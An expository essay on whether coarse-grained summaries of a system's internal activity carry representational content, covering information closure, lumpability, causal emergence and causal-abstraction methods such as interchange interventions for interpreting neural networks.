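# Coarse-grained summaries of internal activity as a source of representational content

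## One system summarising another: the claim and its terms

A coarse-grained summary of a system's activity describes the system's overall condition and leaves out the detail. Engineers build such summaries into control panels. Brains and artificial neural networks may also contain them, wherever one part registers in outline what another part is doing. Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that an internal summary has content, meaning that it is about something and can be wrong about it. According to some theories, the content of experience also comes from such summaries.

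A hypothetical chemical plant has four vessels, each with a thermometer that reads a whole number from 0 to 9, so the readings can form 10,000 combinations. A single lamp labelled "overheating" comes on whenever any vessel reads 8 or more, which happens in 5,904 of those combinations. An operator who sees the lamp on learns that at least one vessel is too hot, but not how many, which ones, or how hot they are.

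Each full set of readings is a microstate of the plant. The rule that sorts microstates into "overheating" and "normal" is a coarse-graining, and the two groups are macrostates. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess consciousness in AI systems, defines coarse-graining as grouping microstates that are equivalent with respect to some large-scale property of interest. Its example is a gas, in which many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature and pressure. Mathematically, the rule is a many-to-one function g, so that g(x) = g(x′) for any two microstates x and x′ in the same group. The readings determine the lamp's state, but thousands of different sets of readings could produce the same state.

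Another engineer might have connected the lamp to the average reading, and then one vessel at 9 with the rest at 0 would not count as overheating. Both rules meet the definition of a coarse-graining, so we need another criterion to choose between them. A leading candidate is information closure, which a summary has when its present state predicts its future states as well as the full detail would.

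In this example, the plant is the summarised system. A reader is any system that takes in the summary and acts on it, such as the operator or an automatic coolant valve.

### The same relation in brains and networks

People imagine things with much of the machinery they use to see them. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) attribute this overlap to efficiency, since a separate simulator would need its own copy of everything that perception has learned. But the overlap also means that activity in visual areas may come from seeing a tiger or from imagining one, and some further process has to tell the two apart. They argue that this process would weigh overall features of the activity, including its sensory richness and how far the person is controlling it. They suggest that circuits in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may be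 responsible.

The prefrontal part is still a proposal, but there is firmer evidence that people rely on a coarse feature. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant only one trial, because people soon learn that some of the stimuli are real. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that the strength of the signal determines whether a person judges it real, so a vivid enough mental image can be mistaken for something seen. Strength is a coarse feature because very many patterns of activity can share the same strength.

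*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that receives two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces, and must report whether the pairs are both alike or both unlike. If a smile is coded as 1 and a frown as 0, two hidden units each subtract one face's value from the other's, in opposite orders, and replace a negative result with zero. Two smiles give (0, 0), and so do two frowns. A smile followed by a frown gives (1, 0), and the reverse order gives (0, 1). A coarse-graining that records only whether the two units are equal groups (1, 0) and (0, 1) together as "different" and loses the order of the faces.

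A second network could take the values of those two units as input and output 1 when they are equal and 0 when they are not. This output is related to the first network as the lamp is to the plant. Researchers train small add-on classifiers of roughly this sort, called probes, to predict a property of a network's input from the network's activity.

| | Plant and panel | Two brain areas | Two networks |
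|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised system | The plant | Visual areas | The network comparing the pairs |
| Microstate | All four readings | The detailed activity of the neurons | The exact values of the two units |
| Macrostate | Overheating | A strong signal | "Same" or "different" |
| Record of it | The lamp | A prefrontal verdict of "real" (proposed) | One number in the second network |

### Two claims about content

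Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what that state is about. The glowing lamp is a vehicle whose content is that the plant is overheating. A first-order representation is about the world, while a higher-order representation is about another representation or the process that produced it. The lamp is first-order because the hot vessel it represents does not itself represent anything. A prefrontal assessment of visual activity would be higher-order if that activity already represents a tiger. Phenomenal character, which is what an experience is like for the one who has it, is distinct from both vehicle and content. A control panel has vehicles and contents, but nobody supposes there is anything it is like to be one.

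These terms let us separate two claims that writers often conflate. The level claim is that a coarse level of a system's activity itself has content, while the record claim is that a second system's record of that level has content.

Geiger and his co-authors make a clear case for the level claim. They assume that the inputs and outputs of the comparing network already have meanings, and ask how anything in between could acquire one. In the simple circuit that describes the computation, one intermediate variable has the value 1 exactly when the two faces have the same expression, and the output depends on it. This role in the circuit gives the variable the content that the expressions are the same. The pair of hidden units plays the same role in the network, so it inherits that content. In a trained network, the vehicle of the content will seldom be as simple as a pair of units. Geiger and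 his co-authors take up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that it may be a set of points in the space of possible activity, which is what a macrostate is.

The record claim concerns a different vehicle and, apparently, a different subject. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", allow that an internal state may stand in for part of the environment or for "another internal state". If the number in the second network is about the first network, the two networks' errors will differ. Suppose we show the comparing network two smiles and then force its hidden units to (1, 0). Its state is now false of the faces, which match, but the second network's record, "different", is true of the first network. Noise in the second network could also produce a false record of a correct comparison.

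The plant satisfies the record claim but not the level claim. The lamp is about the plant, but the plant's overheating is not about pipes, even though it may carry information about a blocked one. Conversely, the hidden units could represent the faces without a second network. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. The same distinction applies to theories of experience. A theory that identifies experience with a coarse level of brain activity depends on the level claim, while higher-order theories of consciousness, which require one brain state to represent another, depend on the record claim.

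### Three conditions for representation

Both claims come cheap if the word "representation" is loose enough. In machine learning, as Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe, it usually means an internal encoding that a model can operate on, and philosophers ask for more than that. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and adapted them to neural networks:

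- Information: the state carries information about something. The lamp tends to be on when a vessel is too hot.
- Use: the system uses that information in performing its task. The operator opens the coolant valve because the lamp is on.
- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong. A short circuit turns the lamp on over a cold plant.

Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory but declines to call them necessary and sufficient. Others, including Geiger's group, have adopted them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activity as a representation when it meets all three.

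Information is the easiest of them to measure. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) start from entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. If s is the feature of interest and r is the state that may represent it, the mutual information between them is I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r), the amount by which knowing r reduces uncertainty about s. Dividing this by H(s) gives what they call sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the plant overheats half the time, so H(s) is one bit. A lamp that is always right has a sensitivity of 1. A lamp that is wrong one time in ten, whichever state the plant is in, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its sensitivity is about 0.53.

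A high mutual information score proves little about content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, though no cognitive system has to be involved. A lamp that comes on only when the plant is *not* overheating also scores 1, because anyone who knew of the reversal could read it perfectly. Baker and colleagues make the same point with prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The wearer's visual system keeps as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet the wearer reaches to the wrong side. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together and includes no notion of error.

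The condition of use excludes correlations that the system itself does not use. Pohl and colleagues describe activity that spills over from one brain area into another but plays no part in processing the feature. A scientist could decode the feature from the second area, even though the brain does nothing with it there. Similarly, a probe's success shows that a network contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. Baker and colleagues count effects on other subsystems as use, as well as effects on behaviour, for instance when working memory holds something that the person never needs. A reader inside the same brain could therefore satisfy the condition without any outward sign.

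The dispute is mostly about whether a representation must be able to misrepresent. In Harding's toy example, the language model BERT marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the mistake by saying that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model represents parts of speech and is wrong about this word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition, and conditions similar to the use condition, but drops misrepresentation on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so do not belong in a test. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* disagrees, holding that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter to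 declare the error. Claims about summaries should meet this stricter requirement, because those who make them say that the summary can be wrong. A record that could never be false of its subject would be just another effect of it, like the warmth of the air around the vessels.

Even so, it can be hard to tell whether a network has made an error. Geiger and his co-authors imagine a network that follows their simple circuit except for a single unlike pair, which it processes as alike. The network misrepresents that pair if judged by the simple circuit, but not if judged by a more complicated circuit that has the exception built in and fits the network exactly. Geiger and his co-authors see two possible reasons to prefer the simple circuit. A larger system may treat the odd output as an error and correct it, and simpler descriptions may predict better in general. Neither reason is decisive,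 so the possibility of error depends partly on the choice of description, at least for states in the middle of a computation.

### Minsky's B-brain

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, is a well-known source for the idea of an inner observer of activity. In *B-BRAINS*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he divides a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, whose only world is the A-brain. He also gave a reason why any such observer has to summarise. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him as saying that no part of the brain can know what is happening in all the others "because there's just too much".

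The B-brain responds to A's macrostates. It might learn to recognise that A is repeating itself and make it stop, or that A is disordered and confused and inhibit the activity, without any concept of what A's activity means in relation to the outside world. Minsky compares it to a management consultant who can assess how a client works without knowing the client's profession. He adds that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on.

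He also describes how the arrangement can go wrong. While A adds up a long column of numbers, B may interfere because A appears to be stuck in a loop. B has misrepresented A if its record means that A is stuck, but if the record means only that A is repeating an operation, it is true and B's mistake is to interfere. The description so far doesn't settle which of these the record means.

The questions raised by a claim of this kind are therefore best taken in order. The first is which summary to use, since one system can be coarse-grained in many ways and most are of no interest. The second is whether the summary captures something that makes a difference, which can be tested by changing the system and observing the effects. The third is whether anything reads the summary, because a summary that affects nothing fails the condition of use. How the reader uses the summary helps to determine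 its content, including whether it is about the world, as the faces are, or about another system's activity. These questions must be answered before there is a definite representation to compare with experience, and before one can ask whether having that representation would give anyone an experience at all.

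## Choosing a summary that can predict itself

Four states can be sorted into groups in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975 ways, and each way is a coarse-graining. The chemical plant has 10,000 microstates, and most of the lamps an engineer could connect to it would be useless, such as one that lit whenever the four readings added up to a prime number.

A summary has information closure if the underlying details don't help predict its next state once the summary's current state is known. Suppose that every vessel in the plant cools by one degree a minute. If the hottest vessel reads 8, the overheating lamp will be off a minute later, but if it reads 9, the lamp will still be on. The lamp is on now in both cases, so predicting whether it will go off requires the thermometers. If a display of the hottest reading replaces the lamp, a 9 becomes an 8 after a minute, an 8 becomes a 7, and the other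 thermometers add nothing to the prediction. The display therefore passes the test, even though it leaves out nearly all the detail.

### Lumpability and information closure

A Markov chain is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Sorting the states into groups usually destroys this property, because the groups visited earlier may give clues about which state in the current group the system is in. A chain is lumpable under a grouping if the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain. It is strongly lumpable if this holds for all starting probabilities, and weakly lumpable if it holds for at least one set of them. A chain is strongly lumpable if and only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group.

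Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model of a gas, in which n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are in the chamber, not which ones, so the chain is strongly lumpable when the summary is the count. A coarser summary can lose this property. With ten molecules and q = 1, suppose we record only whether the left chamber holds more than half of them. The record is then the same for a count of 6, which drops to 5 with probability 0.6, as for a count of 10, which cannot drop to 5 in one step.

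Information closure turns the same idea into a quantity, and it also applies to processes that are not Markov chains. If X is the full state and Z is the summary, the one-step condition is

I(Zₜ₊₁; Xₜ | Zₜ) = 0.

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, called the leak here. It is the number of bits that the full state adds to a prediction of the next summary when the present summary is known. Because the full state determines the present summary, the leak equals H(Zₜ₊₁|Zₜ) − H(Zₜ₊₁|Xₜ), the uncertainty about the next summary given the present summary minus the uncertainty given the full state.

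Rosas and colleagues use a more general definition. The predictor can use the summary's whole past, and its predictions must be as good as those made from the full detail, for any number of steps ahead. In their example, a system cycles through states a, b, c and d, and the summary labels the first two A and the other two B. When the current label is A, the next could be A or B, so the one-step leak is a full bit. But the last two labels together identify the state exactly, so with that much memory the summary predicts itself perfectly.

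### Four states and three ways to pair them

A system with only four states can show the difference between a good and a bad grouping. Each row of this table gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every column also adds up to 1, so in the long run the system spends a quarter of its time in each state. Any summary that groups the four states into two pairs therefore takes each of its two values half the time, and its next value has one bit of uncertainty before any prediction.

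The chain is strongly lumpable under the grouping {1,2} and {3,4}, because the chance of staying in the current group is 0.8 from every state. It is 0.6 + 0.2 from state 1, 0.2 + 0.6 from state 2, and 0.4 + 0.4 from states 3 and 4. The uncertainty about the next group is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, whether one knows the current group or the exact state. The leak is therefore 0.722 − 0.722 = 0, and the summary carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about its own next value.

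Another summary groups the states into {1,3} and {2,4}. The chance of staying in the same group is 0.8 from states 1 and 2 but only 0.4 from states 3 and 4. Knowing only the group gives the average chance, 0.6, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the next group. Knowing the exact state leaves 0.722 bits half the time and 0.971 bits the other half, an average of about 0.846. The leak is 0.971 − 0.846, or about 0.125 bits. The summary predicts itself poorly, since the current group gives only 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits of information about the next one. The exact state gives about 0.154 bits, so this summary keeps less than a fifth of the available information.

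Under the remaining pairing, {1,4} against {2,3}, the system has a 0.6 chance of staying in its current group from every state. The pairing therefore leaks no information, but the current group gives only 0.029 bits of information about the next one.

| Summary | Chance of staying in the group | Leak (bits) | Self-prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} against {3,4} | 0.8 from every state | 0 | 0.278 |
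| {1,3} against {2,4} | 0.8 from 1 and 2, 0.4 from 3 and 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| {1,4} against {2,3} | 0.6 from every state | 0 | 0.029 |
| All four together | 1 from every state | 0 | 0 |
| Each state by itself | 0.6 from 1 and 2, 0.4 from 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.554 |

The leak and the self-prediction measure different things. A summary may leak nothing because it contains everything relevant to its future, or because little about its future is predictable.

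### Causal and computational closure

Information closure is about prediction, and Rosas and colleagues use epsilon-machines to connect it with causation and computation. An epsilon-machine describes a process using the smallest memory that can predict it. Two possible pasts of the process belong to the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for every future. The epsilon-machine consists of these causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. A fair coin has one causal state, because earlier tosses don't affect the next one. The repeating sequence of labels A, A, B, B has four, one for each possible pair of recent labels.

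A summary has its own epsilon-machine, built from its past. One can also sort the detailed pasts of the full system by what they imply for the summary's future. Rosas and colleagues call the resulting machine an upsilon-machine. It includes every microscopic difference that affects the summary. A summary is causally closed when the two machines match, because all of those differences are then visible in the summary itself.

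Rosas and colleagues prove that information closure and causal closure coincide, although requiring matching machines might seem stricter than requiring equally good predictions. The upsilon-machine is the coarsest grouping of detailed pasts that predicts the summary as well as possible. If the summary's own past predicts equally well, its causal states must contain every distinction that the upsilon-machine makes. An epsilon-machine contains only distinctions that are necessary for prediction, so there can be no others, and the two sets of states are the same.

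The word "causal" is justified here only if X describes the whole system. Otherwise, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, the machines capture only predictive relationships, which a hidden common cause could produce. Testing whether changing the summary would change its future requires intervening on it.

Computational closure is a weaker condition. It holds when the causal states of the summary are groups of the full system's causal states, so that a simplified version of the detailed machine runs the summary. For summaries of the present state, information closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse is not true. The grouping {1,3} against {2,4} is a counterexample. In the long run, the two members of a group are equally likely whatever sequence of groups has been observed. The groups therefore form a Markov chain with a 0.6 chance of staying in the same group, and each group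 is a causal state made up of two of the original four. The summary still leaks 0.125 bits. If an experimenter starts the system in state 1, the chance of staying in the same group on the first step is 0.8, but the simplified machine gives 0.6.

Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin even though the full state determines the next group. Both examples contradict a remark in Barnett and Seth's *Dynamical independence* (2021) that a coarse-graining with the Markov property automatically satisfies the paper's closure condition. The remark is true under strong lumpability but not under weak lumpability.

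### Closed levels inside closed levels

Of the 15 ways to group the four states, only four are closed: the full state, the constant that puts all the states in one group, and the pairings {1,2} against {3,4} and {1,4} against {2,3}. Ordered from finer to coarser, closed summaries form a lattice, meaning that any two have a closest common refinement and a closest common simplification. Here the lattice is a diamond, with the full state at one end, the constant at the other, and the two pairings side by side between them.

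Larger systems can have several nested closed levels. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker on a network of five tightly linked communities, two with 10 members and three with 20. The community the walker is in forms a closed level, since the chance of moving to another community is the same from every member. The size of that community forms a coarser closed level. Each step is then equivalent to choosing the size of the next community, then the community, and finally the node. Rosas and colleagues compare such levels to software, which follows its own rules regardless of the details of what the transistors are doing. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the state of individual electrons.

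Symmetry is one source of closed levels. According to *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025), if rearranging the states of a Markov chain leaves its transition probabilities unchanged, grouping the states that the rearrangement exchanges always gives a closed summary. Larger groups of symmetries give coarser levels, and their subgroups give finer ones. In the four-state system, swapping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves the transition table unchanged, which explains why {1,2} against {3,4} is closed. But closure does not require symmetry. Grouping 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 also gives a closed summary, even though states 1 and 4 are not interchangeable, since state 1 stays put with probability 0.6 and state 4 with probability 0.4.

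Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, a simple model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other and the activity settles into one of several stored patterns. The networks had 20 × 20 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and mirror images. The theory predicts one closed level that tracks only the letter, and finer ones that also track, for example, whether it is mirrored. Rosas used each level's state to predict its state 250 steps later. The closed levels predicted their own later states substantially better than random groupings with the same number of groups did theirs. Random groupings are a weak comparison, since hardly anyone would propose one as a summary. Still, the result shows that a network can have a level at which the letter the activity resembles matters and the particular neurons that are active do not.

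### Dynamical independence and causal emergence

Much of this mathematics comes from research on emergence, the appearance of large-scale processes that seem to follow laws of their own, such as the movements of a flock of starlings. Barnett and Seth call a summary dynamically independent if the full system's past does not help to predict it once the summary's own past is known. This is the same as information closure, except that it allows for the influence of an environment. Their contribution is to treat independence as a matter of degree and to search for the summaries that come closest to it. They measure how far a summary falls short using transfer entropy, which here is the information that the full system's past provides about the summary's future beyond what the summary's own past provides.

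This measure does not depend on how much there is to predict. It ranks {1,2} against {3,4} no higher than {1,4} against {2,3}, although the first predicts itself nearly ten times as well. Barnett and Seth accept this and point out that a dynamically independent variable may even be pure noise. They consider this useful to know, since an investigator who finds independent noise in a system can separate it out and see the remaining structure more clearly.

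Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a different standard in 2013, called causal emergence. Barnett and Seth describe it in terms of effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's starting state and its next state when all possible starting states are treated as equally likely. Effective information is high when different starting states reliably lead to different next states. Noise lowers it, as does having many states lead to the same outcome. A summary is causally emergent if it has more effective information than the full description.

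The two standards can disagree in both directions. In the four-state system, the full description has 0.554 bits of effective information. The summary {1,2} against {3,4} is closed but has only 0.278 bits, so it is not causally emergent. A second system has rows (.3 .3 .3 .1), (.3 .35 .35 0), (.3 .35 .35 0) and (.1 0 0 .9). States 1, 2 and 3 mostly lead to one another, and state 4 mostly leads to itself. The full description has about 0.618 bits of effective information. Grouping {1,2,3} against {4} raises this to 0.657, so the summary is causally emergent. But it leaks about 0.041 bits in one step, because the system can leave the larger group only from state 1, and the summary does not distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 3.

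A coarse-graining cannot increase mutual information while the probabilities of the starting states stay the same, so the whole increase comes from changing those probabilities. State 4 has a weight of one quarter in the full description, where all four states are equally likely starting points, but one half in the summary, where the two groups are equally likely. Barnett and Seth object that equal weights of this kind are "purely notional" and do not reflect causation as it actually happens in the system. They also note that many systems with continuous states have no uniform distribution at all. A defender of Hoel's measure could reply that someone who can control only the macrostates would try out each macrostate, not each microstate. If so, the measure suits questions about control from outside, whereas closure suits questions about what the system does when left alone. Someone proposing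 that a level of brain activity carries content needs to say which kind of question they are asking.

### Trivial closure, and too many closed levels

A constant summary, such as a lamp that is always on, is closed because it predicts itself perfectly and no detail about the plant could improve the prediction. The full state is also always closed. Conserved quantities are closed for a similar reason to constants, but they can be informative. For example, Barnett and Seth note that the total momentum of the stars in an isolated galaxy stays the same, so it can be predicted from its current value without any information about individual stars.

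An unchanging summary can be trivial in one system but informative in another. Rosas and colleagues compare two cellular automata, which are rows of cells that hold 0 or 1 and change by a fixed rule. In both cases, the summary is the row's parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under one rule, each cell takes the parity of itself and its two neighbours, and the row keeps its initial parity, so the summary preserves one bit of information about the starting row. Under the other rule, each cell takes the parity of itself and one neighbour, and the row's parity is always even after the first step, so the summary carries no information.

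Rosas and colleagues deal with trivial cases by comparing epsilon-machines. A constant and a stream of independent noise each have a single causal state, so both count as computationally trivial. The comparison also identifies duplicates. If a system contains two exact copies of a process, each copy is a closed summary, but their epsilon-machines are equivalent, so they count as one computation.

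This does not help to choose between the pairing {1,2} against {3,4} and the pairing {1,4} against {2,3}. Both are closed and nontrivial, their machines differ, and neither is a simplification of the other. Self-prediction favours the first pairing, but another system might need information about the second. Rosas and colleagues do not choose between them. They treat the whole hierarchy of machines as showing how the system is organised. For someone who wants to know what a particular internal record summarises, closure narrows 15 candidates to two worth considering but does not help to choose between those two.

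### Near-closure in real data

Small measurement errors usually break exact closure. If the first row of the four-state system changes from (.6 .2 .2 0) to (.61 .2 .19 0), the grouping of {1,2} against {3,4} is no longer closed, although the leak is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Exact closure can also be rare in the systems themselves. Barnett and Seth show that linear models whose next values depend on more than one past step generally have no perfectly independent linear summary unless their coefficients satisfy special conditions.

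Barnett and Seth therefore look for near-independence. In one demonstration, they built a nine-variable model from three connected groups of two, four and three variables, and ran 100 searches for the least leaky summary of each size from one to eight dimensions. They found perfect independence only at two and six dimensions, where the summary covered a set of variables that received no influence from the rest. At five dimensions the best summary leaked a little. Many searches at various sizes stopped at summaries that were better than their near neighbours but not the best available, and Barnett and Seth count these summaries as part of the system's structure too. Their method could handle about 20 variables in a day on a workstation, or about 100 with a shortcut, far fewer than the number of neurons in any brain area.

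Estimates from recorded data also have sampling error. A leak cannot be negative, so a direct estimate from a limited recording will usually be above zero even when the true leak is zero. Barnett and Seth suggest testing whether the estimate differs significantly from zero. But a test on a short or noisy recording will often miss a real leak, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of closure unless the test could have detected a leak large enough to matter.

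Missing detail can also make a grouping look closed when it is not. If instruments could tell only whether the four-state system was in {1,3} or {2,4}, this grouping would seem perfectly closed in their data, because the data would contain nothing finer to improve the prediction. The true leak would still be 0.125 bits. Brain recordings always leave out most of the detail, so a claim of closure holds only relative to what the instruments recorded. The activations of an artificial network can be read in full, but Rosas and colleagues warn that large epsilon-machines are difficult to estimate for any big system.

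### What closure leaves out

A summary can be useful without being closed. The plant's lamp is not closed, since its current state does not predict when it will go off, but it is still a good reason to open the coolant valve. The network that compares pairs of faces processes each input in one pass, so its "same" or "different" state has no later version to predict. For such cases, a better standard may be whether the summary contains the information a particular task requires. Barnett and Seth describe a theory of this kind by Beren Millidge, in which a good abstraction is one that can be used to answer a specified set of questions about the system. Its quality then depends on which questions are specified, whereas closure depends only on the system.

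That independence from any user is attractive in physics. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology, holds that a level of description is well defined if there is closure. But the same independence means that closure cannot establish content. The number of molecules in the left chamber of the Ehrenfest gas is closed, predicts itself and is not trivial, so by the standard of Rosas and colleagues it is a software-like process running on the molecules. It carries information about its own past and future. Yet nothing in the gas uses that information to perform a task, and the count is not about anything that it could misrepresent, unlike a gauge on the chamber, which could stick and show 12 when there were 20 molecules.

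## Testing a summary by changing the system

A summary can predict an outcome well and still be a poor guide to changing it. Spirtes and Scheines use total cholesterol as an example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their hypothetical population, each person has high or low LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high or low HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Total cholesterol is medium whenever one is high and the other is low.

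| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people whose total cholesterol is medium, the rate of heart disease is 0.61, compared with 0.48 in the whole population, so a medium total is a reasonable sign of higher risk. But if a doctor sets a patient's total to medium, the risk depends on how the treatment does it. The risk is 0.8 if the treatment leaves LDL high and HDL low, and 0.1 if it leaves LDL low and HDL high. Setting the total to medium therefore has no definite effect on heart disease. A clinical trial could miss this problem, because it would produce a single figure for whichever drug the researchers chose, and the data would not show that another drug could give a very different one.

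In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt calls total cholesterol "over-aggregated" because one macrostate combines microstates with different effects. His rule is to merge only microstates that have the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines describe a second population in which total cholesterol satisfies this rule. The risk of disease there is 0.1 with a low total, 0.3 with a medium one and 0.8 with a high one, whatever kinds of cholesterol make it up. But the total is still an ambiguous cause of another disease in that population, which depends on HDL alone. A coarse-graining can therefore pass this test for one effect and fail it for another, whereas information closure concerns only the summary's own future.

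Grouping states by what they predict can also produce different groups from grouping them by what they cause. In one of Eberhardt's examples, a horizontal bar and a vertical bar in an image both predict a certain behaviour, but only the horizontal bar causes it. A hidden factor explains the rest of the correlation. The images form four groups according to the probability that the behaviour is absent when they appear (0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1). When an experimenter chooses the image, there are only two groups (0.17 and 0.83). Eberhardt reports a theorem that the causal groups are almost always mergers of the predictive ones, if there is no feedback and the hidden factor meets a technical condition. An investigator can therefore find the predictive groups in recordings, then use a few experiments to learn which distinctions between them make a causal difference.

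### Matching a simple model to a detailed one

A neural network computes in stages, so a claim about how it works usually involves several summary variables and their effects on one another. Causal abstraction tests these together. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, for instance by holding the variable at 1.

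Suppose that L is a detailed model and H a simple one, that τ translates states of L into states of H, and that ω does the same for interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)),

where Run gives the state that a model reaches under an intervention. In words, changing the details and then summarising the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model. Total cholesterol fails this condition in the first population. Both treatments translate into "set the total to medium", but they have different effects on the heart, and the simple model can give only one answer.

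*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention does not establish where the detailed system represents each variable of the simple model. Constructive abstraction, a stricter relation, specifies this by giving each of those variables its own set of detailed variables, with no overlap between sets, and a rule for reading its value from them.

### Swapping a partial sum

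In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a procedure for neural networks. The researcher writes down a simple model of how the network might solve its task, proposes which activity carries each of the model's variables, and tests the proposal with interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces part of its activity with the activity it had on another input.

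Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The simple model adds x and y, then adds z. The hypothesis is that a certain location in the network carries the partial sum x + y. On the input (1, 2, 3), the partial sum is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right and we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activity at that location with its activity on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 9 + 3 = 12, because z is still 3.

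An output of 12 would rule out only some of the alternatives. If the location carried y + z, the output would also be 12 (1 + 5 + 6). The table shows the output expected under several hypotheses when the activity comes from (4, 5, 6) and when it comes from (4, 6, 9).

| What the location carries | Output with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activity from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
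| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the altered network and the altered model give the same output. If D is the set of input pairs that they test,

accuracy = (number of pairs in D on which network and model agree) / |D|.

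A network can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four inputs to a small logical task. There are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables tested. The network's output differs from the model's on six swaps, so it scores 81.25%.

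Unlike a probe, the swap also shows whether the network uses the information it contains. If every swap in the adding network gives the output the model predicts, the z from the other input never affects the output. The network therefore does not use any information about z that the swapped activity may contain to compute the answer.

### Variables spread across neurons

So far the partial sum has had a location to itself. In trained networks, a single neuron often contributes to several variables. Suppose that s is the partial sum, z is the third number, and two neurons have the activations

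n₁ = 0.6s − 0.8z and n₂ = 0.8s + 0.6z.

Later layers output 1.4n₂ − 0.2n₁, which equals s + z, where s is the sum of the first two inputs and z is the third. The activations n₁ and n₂ are −0.6 and 4.2 on (1, 2, 3), and 0.6 and 10.8 on (4, 5, 6). If one neuron carried the partial sum s, swapping its activation from the second run into the first would change s from 3 to 9 and give an output of 12. Swapping only n₁ gives 5.76, and swapping only n₂ gives 15.24, so neither neuron carries s. But 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ = s, so we can rotate the axes, replace s with 9 while leaving z at 3, and rotate back. The activations become 3 and 9, and the output is 12.

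Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns a suitable rotation from examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network, trained to compare two pairs of items, in which researchers could match the variables of the simple model to sets of neurons only after a rotation.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the method on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. The three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and only the complete sum remained by layer 11. Between those layers, x + y was the most accurate of the three partial sums, probably because the model has access to x but not z when it processes y. None of the partial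 sums matched perfectly, so the network did not move from one step of the simple model to the next all at once.

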